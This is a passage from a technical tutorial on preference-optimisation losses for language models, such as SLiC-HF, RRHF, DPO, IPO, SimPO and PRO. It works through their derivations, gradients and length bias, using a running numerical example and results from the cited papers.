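In the table's SLiC-HF column, the better response is longer in both pairs with a nonzero loss. The pair whose better response is shorter had zero loss before training started. Summed scores favour short responses, so when people prefer the shorter response, the model tends to rank the pair correctly already and learns nothing from it. The remaining pairs mostly train it to give long responses higher probability and short ones lower probability, which should make its outputs longer.

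The results fit this account. The SFT model's summaries averaged 23.6 words, and further SFT on the best of eight samples raised the average to 28.3. SLiC-HF, with the same sampling and ranking, raised it to 38.0. People's preference for longer summaries can't explain the whole increase, since it would affect both methods through the choice of the best sample. With SLiC-HF-direct, the length never stopped growing, though the ranking loss fell as expected. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues suspect this was caused by training on summaries written by other models, but they did not test the effect of summed scores.

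Length normalisation gives every response the same total weight, whatever its length, but there is no neutral way to do it. BRIO's exponent $\alpha$ shows how much depends on the choice. Liu and colleagues set it to 2 on CNN/DailyMail and to 0.6 on XSum, a dataset of shorter BBC summaries, copying the values that beam search already used on each dataset. Applied to A, B and C, these exponents give:

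| Exponent $\alpha$ | A | B | C | Order by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SLiC-HF) | −30 | −40 | −12 | C, A, B |
| 0.6 (BRIO on XSum) | −5.0 | −4.4 | −3.0 | C, B, A |
| 1 (RRHF) | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.2 | B, C, A |
| 2 (BRIO on CNN/DailyMail) | −0.075 | −0.025 | −0.12 | B, A, C |

The longest response moves from last place to first as the exponent rises. A larger exponent also shrinks the scores, which partly explains BRIO's large ranking weight of 100. With $\alpha = 2$, a 70-token summary with a summed log-probability of −30 scores only −0.006, and the differences between candidates are smaller still. BRIO's margin $\lambda$ is scaled to match, at 0.001 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.1 on XSum.

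Yuan and colleagues give no reason of their own for choosing an exponent of 1. SimPO, a later method (2024) that also works without a reference model, uses the same length-normalised score.

### What a hinge loss ignores

Functions of the form $\max(0, u)$ are called hinge losses because their graph is flat and then rises in a straight line. While a pair is in the wrong order, training raises the better score and lowers the worse one, and the gradient on each score is the same size whether the gap is 0.01 or 3. Once the order is right, and by at least the margin if there is one, the gradient is zero and the pair no longer affects the model.

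A hinge loss without a margin ignores how much better one response is than another. If people strongly prefer A to B and barely prefer B to C, RRHF treats the two pairs identically and stops separating each pair once the better response scores at least as high as the worse one. A model that gave all its responses the same score would have a ranking loss of zero, and only the SFT term would separate them. DPO instead uses a logistic loss, whose slope shrinks gradually but never reaches zero. PyTorch's documentation quotes a paper that compares DPO to logistic regression and SLiC to a support vector machine, a classifier that uses the hinge loss.

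Giving each pair its own margin, as RDPO does with ratings, restores that information. BRIO bases the margin on the gap in rank, and Winata and colleagues note that SLiC's margin can also depend on the difference in score. The evidence for such margins in hinge losses is poor. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues compared three versions on four summarisation datasets. A constant margin did best, improving ROUGE by 4.27 per cent over SFT, compared with 3.63 per cent for a margin proportional to the difference in quality and 3.49 per cent for BRIO's loss. The differences are small, though, and ROUGE is a crude measure.

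### Why the SFT term is necessary

A pairwise loss constrains the difference between two scores and leaves each score free to rise or fall. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the consequences for a wide class of losses that includes SLiC-HF and DPO. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, that is, the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise each one. For a hinge loss on summed scores, one small training step of size $\eta$ on a pair that still has a loss changes the log-probabilities by about

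$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx \eta\,(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx \eta\,(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2)$$

The gap between the two never shrinks, but when the responses share much of their wording, the product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large and both probabilities can move in the same direction. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$. In units of $\eta$, the preferred response then changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4. The gap widens, yet the preferred response becomes less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues report that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, so both probabilities commonly fall together.

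Adding an SFT term with weight $\lambda$ on the preferred response multiplies $g_w$ by $1 + \lambda$ in the update. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the changes in the example become +1 and −1.5, as the developer wants. With $\lambda = 1$, they become +3 and +1, so the rejected response gains probability too. The useful range in this example is 0.25 to 0.8, and it would differ for every pair. This is one reason a single fixed weight can only be a compromise and developers should track both probabilities during training, as well as the gap between them.

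### Evidence that ranking adds something

Yuan and colleagues tested whether RRHF needs its ranking loss by removing it. They trained Alpaca-7B on the dataset's two responses per prompt and four that the model generated with ordinary beam search. The average reward was −1.03 with both the ranking loss and SFT on the best response, and −1.14 with SFT alone.

Alpaca started at −1.18, so imitating the best response accounts for 0.04 of the improvement and ranking for the other 0.11. The best responses in the training lists averaged −1.00, and only the full loss came close to that. The ranking loss directly lowers the probability of worse responses, which imitation cannot do, and this may be why such a small part of the formula has so large an effect. The 0.11 gain from ranking is well above the 0.04 spread across repeat runs of a similar recipe. However, the reward model that scored the results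 had also ranked the training data.

RRHF changed the model's scores as well as its outputs. When the model ranked the labelled pairs in HH by length-normalised score, its accuracy was 61.8 per cent, up from 45.1 per cent for Alpaca before training. The reward model it learned from reached 68.5 per cent.

SLiC-HF shows a larger gain over imitation. When the ranking model chose the samples, summaries from further SFT on the best of eight beat the references 65.4 per cent of the time, against 86.2 per cent for SLiC-HF. The ranking model also judged the summaries, but the gap was about as wide when a separate reward model chose the samples (63.2 against 82.4 per cent). The ranking and reward models were trained on the same human labels, so they may share some errors. Longer summaries probably account for part of the gain, but human raters still rated SLiC-HF higher when Zhao, Joshi and colleagues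 compared summaries of similar length.

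## Direct preference optimisation compared with a ranking loss

RRHF and SLiC-HF compare the probabilities that the model gives to two responses, and both need an SFT term to keep the model from changing too much. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective, which already penalises movement away from a reference model, and rewrote it to use only preference pairs and log-probabilities. Their loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO), closely resembles a pairwise ranking loss and differs mainly in how large a gap between two responses it treats as enough.

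### From the RLHF objective to the loss

For each prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy, so it is the average reference-relative score of the policy's own output. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

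This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. To check that nothing does better, solve the formula for the reward:

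$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms containing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy and the second is never positive, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the same formula appears in theories of human choice, and that computing the optimal policy exactly requires knowing every available option. This is infeasible for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over texts of every length, and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows some $10^{102}$ texts of 20 tokens alone.

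DPO never computes $Z(x)$. It depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

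Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The last step is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimal policy and to choose the parameters that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

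This is the loss used to train a reward model, with $\beta$ times the reference-relative score $s_\theta$ as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can represent any preferences the Bradley-Terry model allows. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function puts it in this form, and because that term depends only on the prompt, subtracting it changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

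### The gradient and the role of beta

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the reference-relative score. The bracket is the same as in SLiC-HF's hinge loss: it raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one. The factor in front of it, the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong ranking, is the weight that fades as a pair separates. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

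In the RLHF objective, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the loss, it determines how far apart the reference-relative scores of the two responses must be before the gradient becomes small. If three people in four prefer one response to another, the reward gap is $\log 3$, about 1.1, and the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the preferred response by $3^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 3 when $\beta = 1$ and $3^{10}$, or 59,049, at the more usual $\beta = 0.1$. The weight in the gradient falls to 0.12 when the scores are 2 apart if $\beta$ is 1, and 20 apart if $\beta$ is 0.1.

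### A margin set by the reference model

To compare DPO with a hinge loss, write $\delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ for the model's gap between the two responses, and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the same gap under the reference model. Rearranging the terms turns the DPO loss into $-\log \sigma(\beta(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}}))$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that, as $\beta$ grows,

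$$\frac{1}{\beta} L_{\text{DPO}} \;\to\; \max(0,\; \delta_{\text{ref}} - \delta_\theta)$$

SLiC-HF's ranking loss is $\max(0, 1 - \delta_\theta)$, where $\delta_\theta$ is the model's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses. DPO is a smoothed version of this hinge loss, with the reference model's gap replacing the fixed margin of 1. If the reference model assigns the rejected response a higher probability, the margin is negative, and the trained model can meet it while still doing the same.

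Two of the three pairs in the running example have negative targets. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$.

| Pair (better over worse) | Target: the reference model's gap | The model's gap | Gap minus target | DPO loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| A over C | −20 | −18 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| B over C | −27 | −28 | −1 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Every pair started at a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. The loss for A over C has fallen to 0.60 and the model has passed the target by 2, but it still gives C a log-probability 18 higher than A's. SLiC-HF would keep training on this pair at full strength until A's log-probability was 1 higher than C's. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for the region where a policy has improved on the reference model but still favours the rejected response.

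A loss of 0.60 is only slightly below the starting value, so the example doesn't yet show that the loss can be low while the order is wrong. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$, the trained model orders the pair correctly only when the loss is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. For A over C, that is 0.13. The problem is worse when the reference model favours the rejected response more strongly. Suppose it does so by 100 and training halves the lead to 50. The loss and the pair's weight in the gradient are then both about 0.007, so training on this pair has nearly stopped with the order still wrong.

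Gaps of that size do occur. Yang and colleagues measured the reference gap on preference pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a standard deviation of 46.7. They calculate that even the ideal RLHF policy would favour the rejected response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs. That figure depends on the size of the rewards, which look too small. The average correction from the reward, $\Delta r/\beta$, is 0.20 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the average reward gap is 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would then choose the better response only 50.5 per cent of the time. If three people in four chose it, the correction would be 11, and the share of pairs where the ideal policy favours the rejected response would fall to roughly 37 per cent, assuming normally distributed gaps, which is still large.

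It is less clear whether this harms the model, because much of a negative gap can come from length. The reference model gives A an average of −1.6 per token and C −1.2, so if C had been as long as A, its lead would have been 8 instead of 20. A loss on plain summed scores has to overcome the whole lead, while DPO's target subtracts it, so a negative target is useful in this respect.

Chen and colleagues used DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on the HH dataset. In Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, DPO had corrected fewer than a tenth of the pairs that the reference model ranked in the wrong order by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gaps in pairs that were already in the right order. The hard-to-learn pairs were considerably longer than the easy ones, and people's preferences on them tended to be more ambiguous.

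They then multiplied the reference term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A small factor makes a wrong order easier to correct. While the trained models stayed close to the reference model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the models moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The experiment used one small model and 500 prompts from its training set, so it is modest evidence that forcing every pair into the right order by summed score is a poor goal in itself.

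### A corrected loss

Yang and colleagues do want the gap to be positive. Their method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds $\gamma$ times the average gap $\delta_\pi$ over the data to the RLHF objective and then repeats the derivation. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}}) - \gamma \left( \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right)$$

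The new term is a margin that depends only on the reference model, so a developer can compute it once before training. When $\gamma = 0$, the loss is the same as the DPO loss.

The formula doesn't work if taken literally, because the probability of a whole response is tiny. For A, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $e^{32}$, or about $8 \times 10^{13}$. With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.25$, the margin is $2 \times 10^{13}$, which no gap between log-probabilities can offset. The weight in the gradient would stay at 1 for every pair, as in the unweighted version that Rafailov and colleagues warn about.

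The experiments must have used a much smaller margin. One that large would hide the effect of any change in $\gamma$, yet the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.3 to 32.6 per cent when Yang and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.15 to 0.20. In their own result for large $\beta$, the target shifts by only $2\gamma/\beta$, which follows from the formula if both reference probabilities are set to 1. With $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the shift is 5, so the target for A over C moves from −20 to −15 and is still negative.

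On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its ordinary reference model, CPO's win rate was 26.6 per cent, against 25.1 for DPO. The difference was much larger when the researchers deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data, then ran DPO or CPO on the rest. In these tests, which used GPT-4.1 instead of the main comparison's judge, DPO's win rate was between 15.5 and 17.2 per cent and CPO's was between 24.3 and 27.6. The damage lowered CPO's win rate too, which was 34.0 per cent with an intact reference model under the same judge.

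Yang and colleagues also trained with ordinary DPO after raising every negative target to zero. If negative targets were DPO's main fault, this control should have recovered most of the gain, but it scored 23.9 per cent against CPO's 34.0. They conclude that the margin does more than remove negative targets, though what else it does remains open. They also propose a stricter version with a hard constraint, in which the target is roughly the larger of $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ and a positive minimum. They leave testing it to later work, and the closest experiment they ran is the control, which did poorly.

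Developers can influence the quality of the reference model. When the preference data come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, so that its outputs are closer to the data. Chen and colleagues tried the same with several models and found that it hardly improved how well they ranked the responses in each pair, because SFT never shows the model which response is worse.

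### IPO and the missing upper limit

Another objection to DPO is that it can push the two responses in a pair too far apart. Most datasets label each pair once, and for a single label the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, reaching its minimum only at infinity. A larger $\beta$ changes how quickly the gap grows but does not limit it. Azar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports their argument that DPO overfits the data at the expense of the KL penalty whenever people's preferences are close to unanimous. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds, from the same work, that DPO removes the separately trained reward model, which is itself a source of regularisation.

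Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It drops the Bradley-Terry model and directly maximises the probability that a person prefers the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy, minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as RLHF with an unusual reward, the chance of beating a response from the reference model. That chance always lies between 0 and 1, so the reward cannot grow without limit. The loss is a squared distance from a fixed target:

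$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left( \delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is a gap 5 larger than the reference model's. The gap for A over C has grown by 2, so its loss is $(2 - 5)^2 = 9$. Training widens the gap until it has grown by 5, and would narrow it if it grew further.

The difference is clearest when a pair has many labels and both losses are computed from the true share of people who prefer each response. The table gives the change in the gap, relative to the reference model, that minimises each loss.

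| Share preferring the better response | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

Winata and colleagues mention an experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. The experiment used a bandit, a toy problem with a handful of fixed options, so it confirms the argument for that setting but provides little evidence about long texts.

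*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for giving every pair the same target. On the reward scale the target is one half, which corresponds to a 62 per cent preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. Compared with DPO's ideal target, IPO pushes harder on pairs with a weaker preference than that and less hard on pairs with a stronger one. IPO can distinguish close pairs from clear ones when pairs have repeated labels, as the table shows, but not when each pair has only one label. IPO also doesn't stop the target from being negative. For A over C, the target is −20 + 5 = −15, so the model may still favour C when the loss is zero.

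### SimPO and the return to length-normalised scores

SimPO drops the reference model altogether. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give its loss as

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

SimPO's scores are RRHF's length-normalised scores multiplied by $\beta$, and $\gamma$ is a margin. As $\beta$ grows with $\gamma$ fixed, the loss divided by $\beta$ approaches exactly RRHF's hinge term for the pair. At ordinary settings, SimPO is a smooth version of that hinge with a margin of $\gamma/\beta$ in average log-probability per token.

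Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, which gives a margin of 0.15, and the length-normalised scores of A, B and C are −1.5, −1.0 and −1.2. SimPO's loss is 1.54 for A over B, 1.24 for A over C and 0.64 for B over C. RRHF's hinge terms for the same pairs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The last is zero because the model already scores B above C, but SimPO still pushes those two scores apart with a weight of 0.48.

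Of the three pairs, A over B has the lowest loss under DPO and the highest under SimPO. Its DPO loss is lowest because the model's preference has increased most relative to the reference model on that pair. The two methods can therefore concentrate on different pairs in the same data, entirely because they score responses differently.

SimPO uses no reference model, so it needs only one model in memory and a poor reference model can't distort its target. Yang and colleagues say this avoids the problem they found in DPO, but they object that SimPO's score is a heuristic, not derived from a reward objective with a KL penalty. SimPO also lacks the SFT term that keeps RRHF near its starting model, so only a small learning rate, a short run or the gradual flattening of the logistic loss limits how far the model moves.

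### Sorting the losses

Raheja and Pochhi classify the methods by their preference model (such as Bradley-Terry for pairs), by how they limit movement away from the starting model, and by whether they train on a fixed dataset or on fresh samples from the model being trained. They also give a general loss, $\Psi(\beta\delta_\theta - \beta\delta_{\text{ref}})$, where $\Psi(z)$ is $-\log\sigma(z)$ for DPO, $(z-1)^2$ for IPO and $\max(0, 1-z)$ for SLiC-HF.

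The data axis is the most useful part of the scheme because it predicts where DPO can fail and PPO need not. The general loss fits the individual methods much less well. It contains the reference model, which neither SLiC-HF nor SimPO uses. For A over C with $\beta = 0.1$, the survey's version of SLiC-HF would stop at a gap of −10, while the real one stops at +1. The survey gives IPO a target of 1, but the original loss gives one half, so $\beta$ has a different meaning in each version. The survey also links RRHF to the Plackett-Luce model of whole rankings, although RRHF's loss is a sum of hinge terms over pairs.

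The framework's name is misleading because researchers use $\Psi$ in different ways. Azar and colleagues apply it to the probability that a person prefers one response to another, inside an objective to maximise, whereas Raheja and Pochhi apply it to the model's log-ratios, inside a loss to minimise.

Their three axes also leave out the choice of score, which decides the order of the responses in the running example. The table below sorts the same losses by score and target. The last column gives the gap for A over C at which each loss would reach its minimum or begin to flatten, with the settings used above.

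| Loss | Score | Shape | Target gap | SFT term | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Length-normalised | Hinge | 0 | Yes | 0 per token |
| SLiC-HF | Summed | Hinge | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| DPO | Summed | Logistic | Reference gap | No | −20 |
| IPO | Summed | Squared | Reference gap + 1/(2τ) | No | −15 |
| SimPO | Length-normalised | Logistic | γ/β | No | 0.15 per token |

### When DPO matches RLHF

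DPO's derivation starts from the RLHF objective, but the two methods reach the same policy only if several conditions hold:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The labels reflect the true share of people who prefer each response.
- The model can represent the optimal policy, and training gets there.
- The pairs cover the responses that the model might write.

Chen and colleagues prove that with true shares, perfect DPO and perfect RLHF give the same odds between the two responses in a pair, namely the reference model's odds multiplied by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the share who prefer the better one. Yang and colleagues claim that the objectives coincide only if the ideal RLHF policy favours the preferred response in every pair. The two results conflict, and the running example supports Chen and colleagues. If 75 per cent of people prefer A to C,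 both methods aim for a gap of −20 + 11 = −9. They agree even though both would favour C, which violates the condition of Yang and colleagues. The ideal gap would be positive only with a majority of at least 88 per cent.

The condition isn't sufficient either. The reference model already favours A over B by 7, so the ideal RLHF policy favours A whatever the size of the majority. But if that pair has a single label, DPO has no finite optimum, whereas RLHF has one if its reward model has learned the true preference. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution into the Bradley-Terry formula is valid whatever the sign of the gap. They argue that the methods diverge by comparing RLHF on uncertain preferences with DPO on labels that all favour the same response. The difference therefore comes from the labels, and a poor reference model makes it more visible.

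Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, go further and say that DPO does not target the policy in its original derivation. In their framework, the policy being trained generates the pairs, so matching human choices requires an extra loss term that changes with the policy. With a fixed dataset that term would be constant, so their result need not contradict that of Chen and colleagues.

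Real training runs also stop well short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of four open models tuned with DPO or RLHF and found it 19 to 59 percentage points below what perfect training would give. The models gave the better response the higher summed score in only 40 to 42 per cent of pairs, and the higher length-normalised score in 53 or 54 per cent.

Where the conditions nearly hold, DPO can optimise the RLHF objective very well. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training GPT-2-large, an early model with under a billion parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the preference pairs came from the model's own continuations. Across 22 runs with different settings, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained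 on the true reward. This is close to a best case because the texts were short, the preferences were known and the pairs were sampled from the reference model.

Chat data are much further from it, mainly because the pairs don't cover every possible answer. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, P, Q and R, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The data compare only P with Q, and 75 per cent of people prefer P. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy makes P three times as probable as Q, as both policies in this table do.

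| Policy | P | Q | R | DPO loss | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.56 | −1.36 |

The RLHF column assumes that R is as good as Q, which makes Policy 1 the RLHF optimum. Policy 2 writes R almost every time, and the KL penalty makes it far worse under RLHF, but the DPO loss is 0.56 for both policies. The DPO loss would still be 0.56 for both if R were a terrible answer.

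*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* makes the general point that DPO and IPO both control the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not the probabilities themselves. A real model starts at the reference model and won't jump straight to policy 2. But when both responses in a pair lose probability during training, as often happens, the loss doesn't depend on which other responses gain it.

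A comparison between Q and R would settle the question in the toy example. Yang and colleagues state that agreement on pairs extends to the whole policy only if, for each prompt, the labelled pairs link all the responses in a connected graph. They expect ordinary datasets to meet this condition. A prompt with one labelled pair meets it trivially, but its graph contains only two of an astronomical number of possible responses.

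With PPO, by contrast, the reward model scores R and the KL penalty applies as soon as the policy starts to write it. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem showing that methods that learn from a fixed set of pairs need data covering whatever any policy might write, whereas online reinforcement learning needs data covering only what the optimal policy writes. PPO's advantage still depends on a reward model that was not trained on R and must estimate its value from P and Q.

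They also describe a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the model. In the toy example, the penalty would rule out policy 2, because the samples would be full of R. The hybrid needs no reward model, but the developer has to generate text during training, which DPO was meant to avoid.

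## Losses over a whole ranked list

DPO, IPO and SimPO compare two responses at a time, although many datasets hold longer rankings. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked several responses to each prompt. The developers then split each ranking into all its pairs (Tang and Feng, *Beyond Pairwise*, 2025). Many academic studies instead score several responses with a reward model and keep only the best and the worst. Both methods make a pairwise loss usable but distort or discard part of the ranking.

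### What a list adds to its pairs

Splitting a ranking into pairs counts some evidence more than once. Ranking A over B and B over C already implies A over C, yet a pairwise loss treats that as a third, independent comparison. Three independent comparisons have eight possible outcomes, but two of them are cycles, so three responses have only six possible orders. The overcounting grows with the length of the ranking. A labeller can rank eight responses in seven choices by repeatedly picking the best one left, but the ranking yields 28 pairs.

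Pairs also leave out where each response falls in the full ranking. A loss summed over all pairs gives the same weight to misordering the two worst responses as to misordering the two best, although users mainly care whether the model writes good answers.

A ranking of several responses, like a preference between two, doesn't show how far apart they are in quality. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares a list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 to one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A loss that uses only the order trains on both lists in the same way, though the second is close to a three-way tie.

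### PRO

Song and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model and put the language model's own length-normalised score in place of the reward. They then widen the comparison. PRO contrasts the best response with all the others, drops it, contrasts the second-best with those that remain, and continues until only the worst is left. With responses numbered from best to worst and $p_k$ for the length-normalised score of response $k$, the loss is

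$$L_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} e^{p_i}} + w\, L_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised loss on the best response and the weight $w$ grows with the length of the list. The first part is exactly the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking, with $p_k$ as the scores. The Plackett-Luce formula has one more factor, for the last response, but that factor is always 1. Song and colleagues reached the loss through contrastive learning, in which a model learns to pick one correct item out of many, and noticed the match afterwards. With two responses, the ranking part reduces to SimPO's loss with $\beta = 1$ and no margin.

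In the running example, A, B and C have length-normalised scores of −1.5, −1.0 and −1.2. The first contrast gives A a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 1.386. The second gives B a probability of 0.55 against C and a loss of 0.598. The total loss is 1.98, which is worse than the log 6, or 1.79, of a model that scored all three responses equally.

RRHF's gradient pushes A's score up with a slope of 2 and B's and C's down with a slope of 1 each, although people ranked B second. PRO's gradient pushes A's score up (slope 0.75) and C's down (0.79), but barely raises B's (0.04), because the first contrast pushes B's score down and the second pushes it up.

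A further change makes the loss depend on how much better one response is than another. Song and colleagues argue that a response only slightly worse than the best should receive a light penalty and a much worse one a heavy penalty. They divide each score by a temperature taken from the rewards $r$ that a reward model gives:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k/T_k^k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} e^{p_i/T_k^i}}, \qquad T_k^{i} = \frac{1}{r_k - r_i} \;\; (i > k), \qquad T_k^k = \min_{i>k} T_k^i$$

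Dividing by $T_k^i$ is the same as multiplying by the reward gap. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0. In the first contrast, the division reduces the downward push on B from 0.41 to 0.06 and on C from 0.34 to 0.21, so the push on C becomes more than three times the push on B.

The rule depends on the scale of the rewards. If they were 4, 3.9 and 0, the first contrast would push C down by only 0.04 and B by 0.10, the opposite of the intended effect. This happens because average log-probabilities are negative, so a large multiplier shrinks C's term in the denominator almost to nothing. The second contrast compensates here by pushing C down hard, but anyone using the temperature should first check the range of the reward model's scores.

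Song and colleagues tested whether the later contrasts matter by removing all but the first. On the evaluation reward model's 0-to-100 scale, LLaMA-7B's score fell from 58.7 to 58.1 on three-response lists with an added Alpaca response and from 68.0 to 67.8 on lists with an added ChatGPT response. BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, fell by 1.0 and 0.3 points. They take this as confirmation that the full ranking helps, but the drops are small, and the reduced loss scored higher on some subsets of the test data. With three responses, the ablation removes only one contrast, so it doesn't measure what the later ones contribute in a long list.

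Removing the temperature also changed little. The score fell by 0.3 on both the original pairs and the Alpaca lists, and rose by 0.4 on the ChatGPT lists. The temperature mattered much more when the SFT term was also removed.

### Plackett-Luce with DPO's score

Rafailov and colleagues sketched a listwise DPO in an appendix, as *Follow the Winners* (2026) notes, but ran no experiments on it. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, write out the loss. With $g(y)$ for $\beta$ times the reference-relative score, it is

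$$L_{\text{PL-DPO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{g(y_k)}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} e^{g(y_i)}}$$

The unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels in each fraction, as it does with pairs. For A, B and C with $\beta = 0.1$, the scores are 0.2, −0.1 and 0, and the loss is 0.94 + 0.74 = 1.68, down from 1.79 before training.

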